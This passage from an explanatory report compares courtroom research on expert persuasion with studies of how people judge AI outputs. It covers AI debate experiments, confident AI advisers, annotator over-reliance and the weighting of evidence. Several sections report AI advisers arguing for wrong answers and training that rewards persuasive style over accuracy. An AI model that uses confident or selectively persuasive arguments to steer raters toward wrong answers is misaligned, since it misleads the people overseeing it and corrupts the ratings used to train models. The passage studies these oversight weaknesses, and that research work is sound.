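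Asking annotators what swayed them may not help. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers swapped annotators' stated preferences without the annotators noticing. Reward models trained on such unstable preferences learned the errors, with no visible change in the usual performance measures. Jurors also have trouble telling what persuaded them, as described earlier, so this weakness seems to extend from the courtroom to annotation.

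### One adviser or two

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge better after hearing two opposing AI advisers than after hearing one. They recruited 30 people through the annotation platform Pareto and kept 21 after a training phase. In the main test, these judges had four weeks to answer 47 questions about science fiction stories that they were not allowed to read. The AI advisers could read and quote the stories, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine.

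Judges answered 60 per cent of questions correctly with no help, 78 per cent with a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 88 per cent with two models arguing against each other. Khan and colleagues warn that the result depends on verified quotations, because a debater could otherwise invent a different story.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a text to quote from. They recruited 507 people on Prolific for several experiments on unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each made three arguments of up to 100 words. Judges' accuracy rose from 41 per cent before the debate to 58 per cent afterwards. When a single model argued for one side, accuracy went from 51 to 49 per cent.

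This makes debate look better than it was. Guessing between two answers gives 50 per cent, so the judges in the debate group started worse than chance. The percentages imply there were 92 of them, and with so few people, 58 per cent is not significantly better than guessing or than the 49 per cent among the 80 people who heard one side. Debate helped people who began with mistaken beliefs, but the experiment does not show that it made them reliable judges.

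Recchia and colleagues tried a simpler version by showing some participants the model's arguments for both answers before they questioned the model. This did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but these participants did better when the model's initial answer was wrong. Their probability estimates were less accurate overall.

The effect of selecting for persuasiveness may also depend on whether there is an opponent. In experiments with AI judges, Khan and colleagues generated up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. This selection lowered the judges' accuracy when a single model argued alone, but raised it when two models argued against each other. The danger described earlier, that training rewards persuasive style, may therefore be greater when nobody makes the opposing case.

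AI judges are not reliably safer than people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o judged much less accurately when a single adviser was confidently wrong, and debate made it more robust. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped some AI judges and made others worse.

Carro and colleagues also let some human judges discuss the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes. Accuracy was 63 per cent before the discussion and 62 per cent after it. Majority votes did about as well, at 62.5 per cent. The researchers report that voting produced the largest gains, but they measure those gains from before people had read the debate, and individual judges were already about 61 per cent accurate after reading it. For ratings of this kind, developers who combine separate judgments probably lose little by leaving out discussion.

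### Courtroom findings that recur among raters

The table compares the main courtroom claims with what researchers have found when people judge AI outputs.

| Cue or condition | Mock jurors | People judging AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | A steady expert was much more credible than a nervous one | Recurs: workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers |
| Technical language | Jargon may increase the influence of credentials | Complex wording did not significantly change how many factual errors workers reported; these studies did not vary credentials as well |
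| Credentials | Small effects on ratings; uncertain effects on verdicts | Not tested in these studies |
| Fees and frequent testimony | Mock jurors distrusted "hired guns" | No close equivalent, though people complied less with an AI they had caught arguing for a wrong answer |
| Clear or rambling explanation | Clear explanations were more satisfying; verdicts did not differ significantly | Not tested separately from length and content |
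| Opposing expert | Rarely included | Usually helped people more than a single adviser, by amounts that varied widely |

Confidence is the only peripheral cue in the table with a reasonably direct match in tests of AI raters. But most of the courtroom effect came from a nervous speaker, whom AI answers rarely resemble. The tests have not reproduced the possible penalty for too much confidence, though Hosking and colleagues were not looking for answers so assertive that they put people off.

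To test whether something like credentials affects how people rate AI answers, a developer could describe the same answer as coming from a general chatbot or from a specialist medical model, and see whether raters miss more errors in the second case. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a related kind of authority by giving people an AI assistant to help them check facts in AI outputs. People relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. This fits the two-route models, since the evidence gave people something to evaluate for themselves.

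Research on raters also shows how trust changes with repetition. In the quiz, people followed Claude's wrong answers less often as they went on, by about 1.6 percentage points per question. When quiz takers remained confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later advice 61 per cent of the time, down from 73 per cent. Human persuaders did not lose influence in this way.

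Annotators may not learn so quickly in ordinary work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), they corrected tables of emissions data that an AI model had already filled in. The accuracy of the model's first three suggestions did not affect how they treated the next seven. Annotators who viewed AI favourably left more errors uncorrected, though this finding excludes the more than half who had not answered the questions about attitudes. An AI that argues for a wrong answer is also easier to distrust than one that occasionally fills in a table incorrectly.

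### How much weight each kind of evidence deserves

A developer who wants to know how much a cue shifts annotators' ratings may have one estimate from courtroom experiments and another from a direct study of raters. A standard way to combine them is inverse-variance weighting, which gives each estimate a weight proportional to one divided by its variance.

For the courtroom estimate, take the earlier prediction for a new trial, whose variance on the log odds scale was 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10, including differences between settings. Let the direct study have a standard error of 0.15, which gives a variance of 0.0225. If it used exactly the conditions that the developer cares about, its share of the weight is

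(1 / 0.0225) / (1 / 0.0225 + 1 / 0.10) = 44.4 / 54.4 ≈ 82%

The courtroom estimate gets the other 18 per cent of the weight, although its standard error (0.1) is smaller. If the courtroom estimate is 0.4 and the direct estimate is 0.1, the combined estimate is about 0.16. Adding the courtroom evidence reduces the standard error only slightly, from 0.15 to about 0.14.

Direct studies also differ from production annotation, the paid work that developers use for training. Liu and colleagues barred quiz takers from searching the web, and Hosking and colleagues used crowdworkers where a developer might use specialists. The direct study therefore needs its own standard deviation between settings, *τ*, which makes its variance 0.0225 + *τ*².

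The courtroom variance of 0.10 is probably too small as well, because it covers differences between trials but not the difference between a trial and an annotation task. In the last column of the table, doubling the courtroom standard deviation between settings from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the total variance to 0.37. All of these values are illustrative.

| How far the direct study's setting may differ from production (*τ*) | Weight on the direct study, courtroom variance 0.10 | Weight on the direct study, courtroom variance 0.37 |
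|---|---|---|
| 0 (same setting) | 82% | 94% |
| 0.15 | 69% | 89% |
| 0.30 | 47% | 77% |

If both kinds of study are equally far from production annotation (bottom row, middle column), the courtroom estimate gets slightly more than half of the weight because its standard error is smaller. A poor direct test therefore does not automatically outrank a good mock jury experiment. But a study of people rating AI answers is very likely closer to annotation than a murder trial is, so the right-hand column is more realistic.

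The calculation also assumes that both studies estimate the same effect, which is rarely true here. The courtroom example concerned an expert's doctorate, and none of the direct studies described above varied a doctorate or anything similar. Averaging the effect of a doctorate with the effect of assertive wording would produce a number with no clear meaning. The formula cannot correct an error that both estimates share, which could arise if mock jurors and crowdworkers are both less careful than professional annotators.

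Defenders of courtroom research can fairly reply that its value does not depend on this arithmetic. Jury researchers have spent decades separating a speaker's manner from the substance of what is said, and their work suggests tests that AI developers might not think of. The best example is the interaction that Cooper and colleagues reported in the PCB trial. If a source's apparent authority matters more when its answer is too technical to follow, a study that uses only easy questions will miss the problem. The original experiment was small, but developers have good reason to take that possibility seriously because an undetected bias would affect every model trained on the ratings.

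A developer who needs to estimate how many wrong answers annotators will approve should give courtroom results very little weight. The developer can get better evidence quite cheaply by taking answers with known errors, writing an assertive and a plain version of each, and mixing them into annotators' normal work. If annotators approve about half of the answers, roughly 700 independent ratings would give the standard error of 0.15 used above. That number is a small fraction of the ratings Wang and colleagues collected for a single dataset.
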